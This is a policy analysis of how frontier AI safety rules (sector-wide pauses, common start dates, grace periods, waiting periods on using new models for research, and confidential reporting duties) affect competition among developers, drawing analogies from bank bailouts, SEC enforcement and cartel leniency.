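A sector-wide trigger can stop companies whose models pose no danger. C is nine months behind when A reports, and A's safeguards are ready in month 6. Stopping C for those six months does little for safety, because C would not have crossed the threshold until month 9. During the stop, C cannot improve the harmless models it sells, and it might lose customers or funding while its larger rivals rely on income from their existing products.

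Giving developers different duties would solve most of this problem. When the first developer crosses the threshold, every frontier developer could be required to test its best model and report the result confidentially. Only those at the threshold, or likely to reach it before safeguards are ready, would have to stop. C would pay for a test and continue. The regulator would sometimes misjudge a company's progress, so C should have to test again after any large training run.

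A developer may also report crossing a threshold in order to stop its rivals. Alaga and Schuett say that leading companies might do this, and that laggards might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Suppose A is the only seller and makes a profit of $300m a month, and B is about to release an equally good model that would cut A's profit to $120m. Delaying B would be worth $180m a month to A, or $1,080m over a six-month pause. A could claim that its next model, still far from release, has crossed a threshold. It would lose little by pausing work on that model, and if the pause covered all large models, B could not release its own.

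Alaga and Schuett propose guarding against false reports with transparent tests and whistleblower protection. They argue that a false report would need the cooperation of several teams, any of which might expose it. The risk of exposure discourages inventing a result, but a developer could instead exaggerate an ambiguous one, which would be harder for a whistleblower to prove.

Two changes to the rule would help more. First, the reporting developer could stop at once, while rivals stop only after an independent evaluator confirms the result. If confirmation takes a month and the nearest rival is four months behind, the public loses little protection. Second, the pause should cover only models at or near the new level. In the example, B's model is no more capable than the one A is already selling, so B could release it as planned and A would gain nothing from the report.

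Heavy penalties for false alarms would be a mistake, because test results are often uncertain and a developer that fears punishment for being wrong will wait to report until it is sure. The law should punish a developer that knowingly misreports a result and protect one that reports an honest suspicion, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### Do such rules entrench large companies?

Critics on different sides argue that the largest AI companies would benefit from shared limits. Bolt (2026), in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*, warns that regulation could cement their dominance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the big companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Google has endorsed the Banks–Schiff bill, according to a press release published by Capitol Releases, but its support doesn't show that the bill would hurt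 smaller companies.

The worry has a sound economic basis. Safeguards that cost $200m take less than one month's profit from a company that has the market to itself and makes $300m a month, but more than three months' profit from one of three competitors making $60m a month each. A pause widens the gap if established companies can keep selling their current models while a challenger cannot launch its first. By this measure, a rule that binds only the first developer does the least to entrench any company, because the burden falls on the leader.

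Just Security replies that the antitrust bill would protect small developers as well as large ones. Small companies have fewer lawyers to tell them what they may discuss with competitors, and they do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. This is a fair answer to the objection to the bill, which only permits cooperation, but it does not address the objection to a compulsory pause, which a small company could not refuse.

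A better answer would be to make compliance cheaper for followers, who can copy the first developer's published safeguards. Rogers found that many more firms entered device markets after the FDA relaxed its rules, which is encouraging. The AI Futures Project's published safety research could help small developers in the same way, and some of the savings could help repay the company that did the work first.

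Small companies should not be fully exempt, because a small company's model, if stolen or misused, can do as much damage as a large company's model with the same abilities. The rule can spare small developers the burden of a pause while their models are harmless and give them tested safeguards to copy, but they should meet the same safety standard when their models cross the threshold.

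## Choosing the date: common start dates, phase-ins and grace periods

The timing of a safety rule can cause the leading developer to lose its lead, even if every developer must meet the same standard. A legislature can set one start date for everyone, phase the duties in from the largest companies down, or allow a grace period before it punishes breaches. Regulators mostly use these options to make a new rule easier to obey, but the choice can also change who reaches the market first.

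### What each device does to a lead

In the three-developer example, A crosses the threshold in month 0 and B in month 4. If a common-date rule forbids any release at the new level before month 6, both release in month 6 and A loses its four-month lead. Under a six-month equal-hold rule, A also releases in month 6, but B has to wait until month 10.

If developers A and B cross the threshold at times a and b, a hold of the same length for each leaves A's lead at b − a. If A must instead wait for a common date D after its crossing, its lead shrinks by the length of the wait, to b − D, or disappears if B crosses before D.

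| Rule | A releases in month | B releases in month | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 4 | 4 months |
| Equal hold of six months | 6 | 10 | 4 months |
| Common date in month 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 month |
| Common date in month 6 | 6 | 6 | None |
| Six-month holds, with three months' grace for B | 6 | 10 | 4 months |
| Six-month holds, with eight months' grace for B | 6 | 4 | B leads by 2 months |

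In the last two rows, A's report starts both A's hold and a grace period for B. With three months of grace, B is still a month short of the threshold when the period ends, so it is subject to the same hold as A. With eight months, B releases before A and can sell without safeguards until month 8. A grace period longer than the lag is in effect a first-only rule with an expiry date. If A could also release during the grace period, it would keep its lead, but the public would have no protection from either model.

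A common date helps a regulator worried that developers won't report. If the law fixes the date in advance, reporting doesn't bring a hold on A any sooner, so A has no reason to wait for B to report first. But A could still skip the test, release in month 0 as if its model were harmless, and keep a lead it would lose by testing and reporting honestly.

The effect of a phase-in depends on how the law orders the phases. If the largest companies must comply first and the leader is one of them, a smaller rival close behind can release its model without the required safeguards until its own phase begins. California's revenue threshold has a similar effect, but it sets no date for smaller companies to take on the same duties.

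Common dates work much better for duties that don't delay a release. If every frontier developer has to publish its safety framework or run a particular test by 1 March, the developer that crosses the threshold first does the same work as its rivals and loses no sales.

### Nine banks on one day

In October 2008, the US Treasury deliberately treated strong and weak companies alike. Ten days after Congress authorized it to support the financial system, it first used that power by putting capital into nine institutions at once, according to *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America*, a report by SIGTARP, the special inspector general who audited the rescue. The nine, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, held about 75% of US bank assets, according to ABC News' *Government Watchdog Says Treasury and Fed Knew Bailed-Out Banks Were Not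 Healthy*.

A bank that took the money alone would have looked weak. The Washington Times (2009) reports that officials therefore wanted all nine banks to accept, and that executives at several of them told auditors that officials had forced them to accept despite their reluctance.

The plan worked, at least in the short run. In *Paulson's gift*, Veronesi and Zingales (2010) estimate that it raised the value of the banks' debt, shares and other financial claims by $130bn, at a cost to taxpayers of $21bn to $44bn. They attribute the net gain of $86bn to $109bn to a lower chance of bankruptcy. Short-term lenders had been close to refusing to renew their loans to the weaker banks, which can cause even an otherwise sound bank to fail.

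Chicago Booth's *Paulson's Gift* explains that most of the gains went to the banks' bondholders. Citigroup's and Goldman Sachs' shareholders gained roughly $8bn each, while JPMorgan's lost $34bn. These figures are rough because they come from market prices over a few days of panic. But a loss for JPMorgan makes sense if investors had expected it to take business from weaker rivals, which the government then rescued on the same terms. Under a common-date rule, the leading AI developer would be in JPMorgan's position.

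The government might also have got a better deal if it hadn't treated the banks equally. Three weeks earlier, Warren Buffett had invested in Goldman Sachs for a 10% dividend, while the Treasury accepted 5%. On Buffett's terms, the government would have kept 30 to 40% of the value it created without paying anything. Chicago Booth suggests that the government had little room to negotiate because it needed every bank to agree. Unlike a statute, a voluntary agreement among AI developers to start on the same day would also need every company's consent, so the most reluctant one could insist on easy terms.

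Treating all nine banks alike also made the government less honest about their condition. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called them all "healthy institutions", and the inspector general later found that this claim had damaged the programme's credibility, according to IBJ. An AI regulator that imposes a common date should not imply that every developer's model is equally dangerous, or equally safe.

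The equal treatment did not last. SIGTARP's *The legacy of TARP's bank bailout known as the Capital Purchase Program* (2015) reports that some of the largest banks wanted to escape the stigma of staying in the programme, and the Treasury let them leave without meeting its criteria. The Treasury held smaller banks to stricter standards. A rule that makes all developers stop together should also specify in advance what each must show before it can start again.

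### Bitcoin funds and derivatives

A common date has much smaller drawbacks when everyone is ready at about the same time. On 10 January 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued a single order approving eleven funds that hold bitcoin directly. Its chair, Gary Gensler, said that reviewing the applications side by side would help create a level playing field. A staggered start could easily have let the first fund dominate the market. In October 2021, ProShares had launched the first US fund based on bitcoin futures, three days before its nearest rival, and it went on to dominate that market.

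The funds were nearly identical, so a three-day head start would have rewarded luck with the paperwork more than a better product. But Grayscale had done more than the other applicants to open the market. It had sued the SEC for rejecting its fund and won in a federal appeals court in August 2023. Its rivals benefited from the ruling and started trading on the same day as Grayscale. BlackRock, which had applied only in June 2023, soon had the largest fund. A generic drug maker in Grayscale's position might have had 180 days of exclusivity as a reward for the lawsuit.

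An AI developer's lead is harder to dismiss as luck, since it may reflect years of research. If several developers finish their safeguards within a few days of each other, a regulator could reasonably clear them together, as the SEC did, but it shouldn't make the first to finish wait months for the rest.

Derivatives regulators chose a phase-in instead. After the financial crisis, they agreed that firms trading derivatives without a clearing house should set aside collateral, called initial margin, in case one side defaulted. The requirement first applied in September 2016 to groups with more than about $3 trillion of these contracts, and regulators lowered the threshold in stages until it reached $8 billion in September 2022.

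The largest dealers had to comply first, but the rules protected them from losing their smaller customers. A trade required initial margin only if both sides were above the threshold for that stage, so a large bank didn't have to demand collateral from a small pension fund, which could have avoided the demand by going to a smaller dealer. AI developers have no equivalent protection, because if A has to restrict what its model will do for customers and B does not, all of A's customers can switch to B. A drafter who wants to phase in AI duties by size should first check that no small developer is close to the capability threshold.

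The phase-in was also meant to start on the same day worldwide, but the EU missed the date. The United States, Japan and Canada began on 1 September 2016, and the EU followed on 4 February 2017. Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore delayed their own start after the EU did. The largest American dealers were under the new rules for five months before the EU applied its own. That is longer than B's lag behind A, so a similar delay between two countries' AI rules could let a developer in the later country overtake one in the earlier country.

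### Grace periods in drug tracing and the EU AI Act

The US law on tracing prescription drugs shows how a grace period can grow. Congress passed it in 2013 and gave the industry ten years to build an electronic system to track each package from manufacturer to pharmacy. The duty took effect on 27 November 2023, but the FDA had already announced that it would not enforce the main requirements for another year. As that year ran out, the agency granted further exemptions to companies that had at least tried to connect to their trading partners' systems. Manufacturers had until May 2025, wholesalers until August and larger pharmacies until November of that year. Small pharmacies had until November 2026.

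The order of those dates makes sense, because a pharmacy can't check a package's data until the companies above it in the chain have sent it. A manufacturer that finished on time in 2023 had spent its money earlier than a slower competitor, but it didn't lose customers by tracing its drugs. An AI developer that complies early may well lose customers, since its safeguards can delay a release or block uses that a rival still allows. Each extension would then reward the rivals that had put off the work. Even so, a developer that wants more time should have to show what it has already done, as the FDA required.

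The EU AI Act contains two grace periods for general-purpose models. The duties for models with systemic risk, which include documented adversarial testing, protection against theft and prompt reporting of serious incidents, have applied since 2 August 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that the EU did not change these duties when it simplified the Act in 2026. Under the first grace period, the Commission could not enforce the duties with fines until 2 August 2026. Under the second, models already on the EU market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

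The year without fines applied to every provider, so it didn't single out the leader. The extra time for older models favours whoever releases first. A provider that put a model on the market in July 2025 got two years to comply, while one that released an equally capable model a month later had to comply immediately. This is the reverse of a first-mover penalty, but it gives developers a reason to rush a release before the deadline.

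There is little sign that developers rushed releases to beat the deadline. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. Either company could have gained older-model status by launching about a week earlier. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, before the deadline, but its timing has no obvious connection to the Act.

The calm of August 2025 doesn't show that developers would behave as well under a stricter rule. The Commission's guidelines treat later work on the same large pre-training run as part of the same model, so a version launched after the deadline might still have counted as an older one. Developers also had little to gain by launching before the deadline. Nobody faced fines in the first year, and AI companies replace their models so quickly that an exemption lasting until 2027 would mostly protect models that few people still used. Avoiding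 a six-month hold would be worth far more to them.

### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a delay that would apply to research inside AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five principles, including a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". By this Amodei means AI models building their own successors, which build theirs in turn, without human intervention or understanding.

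AI companies already use their models for ordinary research chores such as writing code to filter data, so a law needs some way to separate permitted uses from restricted ones. Amodei proposes a waiting period. A developer that trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before anyone could use it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could increase the wait substantially.

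Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) offer some theoretical support for limiting speed. They study a regulator that cannot see what developers learn, either from scaling up a technology or from the passage of time, and show that an adaptive cap on the technology's growth rate gives the best worst-case guarantee. Among policies with that guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator would not later want to abandon. A waiting period is a cruder limit, because it delays the use of each generation of AI to build the next but doesn't restrict how large a step each generation can be.

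Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, promising not to use "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" for capability research in the first 14 days after training, as quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work, and Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026), *AI*. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure to keep pace with rivals.

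Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar results from the same model, so the two estimates are not independent. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week delay to pre-training would push it back by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer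 one.

These figures also roughly show what a developer loses by waiting alone. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the leading US companies no more than a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead, a 14-day wait would use up about two weeks of that lead, a loss it could probably accept. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up most or all of it. That would explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and wants a law for the rest. Its June call for a joint pause likewise applied only if other leading developers in several countries stopped "under the same conditions", Fortune (2026) reports.

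Häggström thinks this gets the ethics backwards. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not its competitors follow. He calculates that waiting 14 days per generation would add up to only 84 days, even if six more generations of models remain before humans lose control and no research happens during each wait.

Amodei would presumably reply with what he calls the "Race to the Top". He writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He says this works best for the company in the lead. If he is right, a voluntary wait might spread, but the evidence is his own account of recruitment. OpenAI published its own proposal for limits within hours of Amodei's essay, and Parekh (2026) notes in a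 second post that the proposal included no waiting period.

### Does everyone wait?

Whether Amodei's proposal penalises the leader depends on a detail that the wording leaves open: what a new model must be "significantly" better than.

Suppose developers must wait 60 days before using a more capable model for research. Developer A finishes a new model on day 0, and developer B finishes an equally capable one on day 70. If the law compares each model with the same developer's previous best, both have to wait. A can use its model from day 60 and B from day 130, so A is still 70 days ahead. If the law compares each model with the best in the industry, B doesn't have to wait, because its model is no better than A's. B can use its model from day 70, so A's lead shrinks to 10 days, and the 60 days it lost are a first-mover penalty.

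Anthropic's phrase about advancing "the frontier" reads more naturally as a comparison with the whole industry. In a voluntary policy, that reading matters only when Anthropic is behind, because a model that only caught up with a rival's might not need to wait. In a statute, the same phrase could create a rule that binds only the first developer to cross a threshold.

A more detailed scheme has a similar problem. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would cover a family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than "the last model to complete its wait". If that means any company's last model, a developer could gain by slowing down. With a 60-day wait, B would have to wait until day 110 if it finished its model on day 50, because A's model would still be waiting. If B finished eleven days later, after A's wait had ended,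 it could start straight away. A drafter can avoid this by writing "the same developer's last model to complete its wait".

The scheme handles the problem of silence better because the wait would run from the day a developer filed a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. A developer that kept its model secret would delay the day it could lawfully use it, so it would have a reason to file early. Because it could still use the model in secret, the auditor would need to see what the company's models were doing.

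The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for models used in AI research avoids the comparison because it depends only on a model's age. The project points out that the public would therefore probably get a model before its own developer could use it for research. The same could happen under a shorter wait. If A starts selling during its wait, B could buy access and use A's model to improve its own. Amodei's legal version seems to forbid this, since it restricts what anyone may do with the model, but Anthropic's 14-day promise covers only Anthropic. A statute should explicitly apply the wait to customers too.

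### Setting the length of a grace period

A grace period for followers is useful when they need time to copy safeguards that the first developer has already shown to work. It should be long enough for them to do the copying, but it must end before they have a dangerous model to sell. To find the right length, a drafter needs three estimates:

- L, the lag between the first developer's crossing and the follower's;
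- P, the time from the first crossing until the regulator publishes safeguards that work;
- s, the time a competent follower needs to put those safeguards in place.

If the grace period starts when the regulator publishes the safeguards, its length g should satisfy

s ≤ g ≤ L − P.

In the three-developer example, A's safeguards are ready after six months, so P is 6. Suppose a follower needs two months to copy them. C crosses in month 9, so L − P is 3 and its grace period can be two or three months. B crosses in month 4, before the safeguards exist, so L − P is −2 and no grace period works. B must hold until its own safeguards are ready.

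The regulator has little control over the lag, but it can publish sooner. If A shared what it learned as it went and the regulator could publish usable safeguards by month 2, B would have exactly the two months it needed.

The cases from 2026 suggest that these periods should be short. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, so P might be about two months. If the nearest US rival is three months behind and needs one month to copy the safeguards, the grace period has to be exactly one month. A one-year period like the FDA's would let every US follower catch up, and probably the leading Chinese developers too, whom Amodei puts six to twelve months behind. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* puts the gap at about six months, since the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, had a general capability score that a US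 model first exceeded on 23 April.

All of these estimates could be wrong by a month or more, which is as long as the grace period. A drafter should therefore use the shortest plausible lag and add a second limit, so that the period ends after 30 days or when the follower's own model crosses the threshold, whichever comes first. If the regulator has overestimated the lag, the follower then loses some preparation time but can't sell a dangerous model without safeguards. The second limit depends on the follower testing its model honestly, so the regulator should require a test at the start of the period and another before any release.

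The lag also limits how long a leader can keep its lead while waiting for rivals that have not agreed to stop. Under the plan in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), safety-minded companies would voluntarily pause for as long as their joint lead over the nearest company outside the group. The same limit applies to a common start date. If the time between the leader's crossing and that date is longer than the lag, the leader will have no lead left.

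Models already on sale when a rule begins need their own grace period, because withdrawing them overnight would disrupt customers. This period can equal s, the time it takes to add the safeguards. To keep developers from rushing out models to qualify, the law should give the grace period only to models that were on sale before the legislature published the bill. The grace period should also end as soon as further training makes the model substantially more capable.

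## Getting the first developer to report

A regulator can't start a hold or a grace period until it knows that a developer has crossed the threshold. The developer usually knows first, and may be the only one to know for a while. Whether it tells anyone depends on what it expects to happen next.

### What a developer risks by reporting

| Risk | Remedy | What the remedy leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A hold that rivals escape | The same hold for every developer, counted from its own report | The cost of the hold itself |
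| Bad publicity | A confidential report to the regulator | Leaks and good guesses |
| Telling rivals what is possible | A notice that describes the ability but not the developer or its methods | Rivals still learn that somebody has done it |
| A fine, if the report reveals an earlier breach | A lower fine for a prompt, voluntary report | Little benefit where fines are already small |

The hold usually matters most. If each of the three developers in the earlier example faces a six-month hold that starts when it reports, A loses $1.2bn by waiting for B, just as it does under a sector-wide trigger. A would do better by staying silent only if publicity and help to rivals cost it more than that, or if it was willing to release the model without testing it.

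The hold has to start when A reports crossing the threshold. If it started at the crossing, A could say nothing for six months and then claim that the hold was already over.

Telling rivals what is possible is a smaller risk, though still an expensive one. If A's report encourages B to work faster and cross the threshold one month sooner, B also comes off hold a month sooner. A then sells alone for three months instead of four and loses $180m. A notice that doesn't name A reduces this loss only if B needed to know who had succeeded, or how, and not just that somebody had.

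### Why banks avoided the discount window

Banking provides a rare measurement of how much companies will pay to avoid being seen asking the authorities for help. The Federal Reserve lends to sound banks against collateral through its discount window. Banks have long been reluctant to use it because anyone who finds out may conclude that the borrower is in trouble. Economists call this reluctance stigma.

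The Fed had tried to remove the stigma before the financial crisis. In 2003 it stopped asking healthy banks why they needed the money. In August 2007 it halved the extra interest it charged and said it would view borrowing as a sign of strength. Few banks borrowed, so in December 2007 it opened a second channel, the Term Auction Facility, which auctioned loans to the same banks against the same collateral.

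Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011), in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, used the auctions to measure the stigma. A bank that bid below the window's rate paid less than the window charged if it won, and if it lost, it could still borrow from the window on the day the winners received their money. A bank that bid above the window's rate risked paying more for a loan that was no better, and the only good reason to do so was to avoid the window.

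More than half of the participants bid above the window's rate at least once between December 2007 and September 2008. On average, banks were willing to pay an extra 0.44 percentage points, or $4.4m a year on each $1bn borrowed. After Lehman Brothers failed, the premium rose to 1.26 points across the sources of funding in the study, and to at least 1.43 points in the auction.

The auction attracted far more borrowing than the window had. Banks approached the Fed together, and bidding set the rate. The money arrived three days later, so taking part didn't suggest that a bank was desperate for cash that day. No bank could take more than 10% of the money on offer, so a fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners. The Treasury took a similar approach in October 2008, when it put capital into nine banks at once so that none would stand out. Hu and Zhang (2018) also point out in *Borrowing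 Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies* that banks avoided the window while using the auction, although the borrowing requirements were the same. Some banks probably took part because a low bid could win a loan for less than the window charged, but that can't explain the high bids.

Armantier and colleagues found no evidence that a bank worried less about borrowing from the discount window after many of its peers had done so the week before. An AI regulator therefore shouldn't expect the stigma to fade just because several developers have reported separately. It could instead require every frontier developer to file its latest test results on the same day each month, whether or not it has crossed a threshold. Outsiders then couldn't infer from a filing that a developer had crossed one. A developer that crossed between filing dates would still have to report at once, but it could do so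 privately, without changing its public filing schedule.

Secrecy is harder to keep when the group is small. Banks in the New York district, the largest, were less likely to bid above the window's rate than banks elsewhere. One likely reason is that the Fed published weekly lending totals for each district, and in a small district the total could reveal who had borrowed. There are only a few frontier AI developers. If five of them file and the regulator announces that one has crossed the threshold, each of the others has only four candidates, and a delayed product launch may reveal which one it was.

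The stigma also outlasted attempts to remove it. In March 2020, the eight largest US banks announced that they had borrowed from the window, hoping to encourage others, and the Fed stopped publishing totals by district. Yet *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) found clear evidence of stigma between 2014 and 2024. Banks that paid more than the window's rate could have cut their interest bill by 10.1% by using the window, compared with 7.5% in the earlier crisis. Banks that used it were less likely to fail than a typical bank, so the belief that borrowing signals weakness persisted even though it was wrong on average.

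The stigma may be weaker for an AI developer, because a report that its model is dangerous also implies that the model is very capable. But if reporting does become stigmatized, the regulator may find that hard to reverse. Making reports routine from the start is easier than doing so after the first one has caused a scandal.

### What happened to firms that reported themselves

From 2021, US regulators fined dozens of financial firms, starting with JPMorgan, whose staff had discussed business on personal phones and apps such as WhatsApp without keeping the records the law requires. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) announced a $125m penalty that December and urged other firms to report their own failures before investigators found them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2021) fined JPMorgan another $75m the same day.

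JPMorgan's SEC fine was no heavier for being first. Nine months later, the SEC (2022) fined eight other large banks and brokers the same $125m each. Firms that reported themselves paid much less. In September 2023, the investment bank Perella Weinberg paid $2.5m after reporting itself, while the other firms in the same announcement paid between $8m and $35m, according to the SEC (2023). A year later, another investment bank, Qatalyst, paid nothing. The SEC's *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined* (2024) explains that Qatalyst had investigated itself in response to the earlier cases, reported what it found and fixed the problem.

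These amounts don't show how large the discount was. Two other firms that reported themselves in 2024, Canaccord and Regions, paid $1.25m and $750,000. Two firms that hadn't come forward paid less than either, $400,000 and $325,000. The SEC also considers a firm's size and the extent of its violations, although Carlton Fields' *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications* quotes an SEC official who called self-reporting "the most significant factor in terms of moving the needle on penalties". Despite the discount and the invitation in 2021, only four of the 16 firms or groups in the 2023 and 2024 announcements had reported themselves.

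The firms that settled early eventually suffered something like a first-mover penalty. Cook and Ruppert's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements* explains that 77 members of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, settled between 2021 and 2024. They had to hire outside consultants, apply to keep their membership and accept closer supervision. In January 2025, the SEC settled very similar cases without most of these burdens. Sixteen of the earlier firms asked for the same terms. The SEC was not persuaded that they were "in effect, being penalized for settling earlier than other respondents", according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Denies Bid to Modify 16 Firms' Texting Fine Orders* (2025).

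The SEC had some good arguments. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Denies Motions Challenging Settlement Terms for Off-Channel Communications* (2025) reports that the firms had agreed to their terms voluntarily, and that one later firm with an especially light settlement had reported itself. If regulators reopened old settlements whenever policy changed, no case would ever be finished. But Cook and Ruppert, who run FINRA and its supervision of members, thought fairness called for treating the two groups more alike, and FINRA began easing the supervision it controlled. Firms that had waited even longer did better still. In March 2026, the SEC's Mark Uyeda said the agency would no longer prioritise cases that involved only messaging (Nicodemus, 2026).

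An AI developer that watched this happen could reasonably decide to let another developer go first. To reassure developers, a statute can include a clause that automatically extends any easier terms to those already under a hold. If the regulator requires a five-month safety review from A and later accepts a two-month review from B, A's remaining obligations should shrink immediately. The clause can't make up for months that have already passed, so the regulator would still need to settle its main requirements before the first case.

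Lower sanctions also help only if the full sanction is large. A discount on fines as small as California's would hardly affect a developer's decision, so a legislature with such fines has to rely on the other remedies.

### Why cartel members race to confess

Competition law goes further and reserves full immunity for the first to confess. Companies in a cartel secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers, and they hold most of the evidence themselves. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy* explains that the first member to report can avoid prosecution if it cooperates and meets certain other conditions. It must now also report promptly. If it reports before an investigation has begun, the department's *Criminal Enforcement* manual also requires that the authorities have not already heard about the conduct from another source.

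Suppose a cartel is worth $100m to each member, the fine is $300m, and investigators working alone have a 10% chance of proving the case. If a member is certain that nobody else will confess, the expected value of staying silent is 0.9 × $100m − 0.1 × $300m = $60m. Confessing brings immunity but ends the cartel, so it is worth nothing, and the member stays silent. If the member instead sees a 30% chance that another member will confess, its chance of escaping the fine falls to 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. Silence is then worth 0.63 × $100m − 0.37 × $300m, a loss of $48m, so the member should confess first.

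This works only because the other members are liable too. If A alone could be fined, B would have no reason to seek immunity, so A wouldn't worry about B reporting first. A's only worry would be the one-in-ten chance that investigators catch it.

Leniency is hard to evaluate because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, instead predicted how the number of discovered cartels should change. If a stronger leniency policy helps to catch cartels and also deters new ones, discoveries should rise when it begins and later fall below their old level, and twenty years of US cases fit that pattern.

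Harrington and Chang (2015), in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program*, call the empirical studies as a whole "decidedly mixed and tentative", and show how leniency could increase the number of cartels. Handling confessions takes up the authority's time. If it then investigates less on its own, the remaining cartels have less to fear, and the total number of cartels can rise even while many firms apply for leniency. Firms also tend to confess once they feel threatened. In the European Commission's cartel decisions from 1996 to 2014, 184 of the 338 leniency applications came after the Commission had opened an investigation. An AI regulator should therefore keep a separate budget for inspections and not treat a large number of reports as proof that few developers are hiding.

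Leniency needs some changes before it can work for AI. Crossing a threshold is not an offence, and A's rivals took no part in it, so they may have no evidence against A and nothing to confess. Developers will race to report only if the law makes each of them liable for failing to report, and if one developer's report makes the others easier to catch. A rule requiring all frontier developers to test their best models as soon as one reports would meet the second condition.

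Suppose A and B have both secretly crossed the threshold. Each expects to gain $500m from silence and faces a $1bn fine, with a 30% chance of detection. The expected fine is $300m, so under the reporting condition from earlier both stay silent. Now suppose that a report by either one leads to tests with a 90% chance of exposing the other developer. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will report, A's chance of detection rises to 60% and its expected fine to $600m. A is then better off reporting first, if leniency spares it the fine.

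The first developer shouldn't be the only one to benefit, though. The regulator needs B's report as much as A's because it describes a different model, whereas a second confession may add little to what investigators already know about a cartel. A better rule would give each developer its own deadline, perhaps 15 days after the test result, with no penalty for reporting on time. A developer that missed the deadline but came forward before an inspector arrived could still pay a reduced penalty.

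A late reporter should also have to give up whatever it earned from the delay. Otherwise A could stay quiet until B reported, then ask for leniency and keep the extra profit. Leniency should not shorten the hold or weaken the safeguards, because a developer's honesty does not make its model less dangerous.

### Who sees a confidential report

Two existing models for AI reporting differ in what stays secret. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts a practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a software flaw warns those who can fix it before telling the public. A dual-use capability, such as finding flaws in software, can do serious harm but may also be useful for defence.

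Under the proposal, Congress would appoint a coordinator inside the US government. "Finders", who could be AI developers or independent researchers, would send it evidence of dangerous capabilities. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", mainly agencies organised by type of risk, to give them as much time as possible to respond before the news became public. In one example, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government and AI companies use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar without a coordinator when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

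The proposal keeps the capability secret from the public for a time, but the developer's rivals may still learn of it because AI companies are among the defenders. This could discourage the first developer from reporting. A drafter can reduce the problem by limiting each recipient to the information it needs. The coordinator needs the full report, including the developer's name, the test results and enough technical detail to check them. A power company needs to know what kind of attack to expect and how to prepare. A rival developer needs to know which test to run and which safeguards work, but not which developer reported or how it trained the model. A developer may show an outsider evidence that it would redact from a published report, as Anthropic did with METR.

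O'Brien and colleagues also warn that vague definitions distort reporting. Companies may report so much to avoid liability for omissions that they overwhelm the coordinator, or they may report too little if they fear the law won't protect a report. A rule should therefore name the tests and scores that require a report, and protect anyone who reports in good faith, even if the model proves to be below the threshold.

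California's SB 53 lets fewer people see reports. Large frontier developers confidentially send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Both these summaries and the reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. The state can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the office must also publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents.

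SB 53 thus protects a developer from publicity and keeps its findings from competitors, but it has no system for warning the organisations that might be attacked. Its reporting is also slow. A developer that discovers a crossing just after sending a summary may not have to report again for three months. If its nearest rival is four months behind, the state then has one month to prepare before the rival crosses too. And because the duty covers assessments of risk from internal use, the summary might not plainly state that the model has crossed a threshold. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy, and its reporting schedule suits that purpose better than it suits an emergency.

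A legislature could combine California's protection for the developer with a coordinator who can warn others within days. It should also bar the regulator from using a confidential report to impose a hold on the reporting developer alone. Otherwise, confidentiality would protect the developer's reputation but not prevent its largest loss, which would come from being held back alone.

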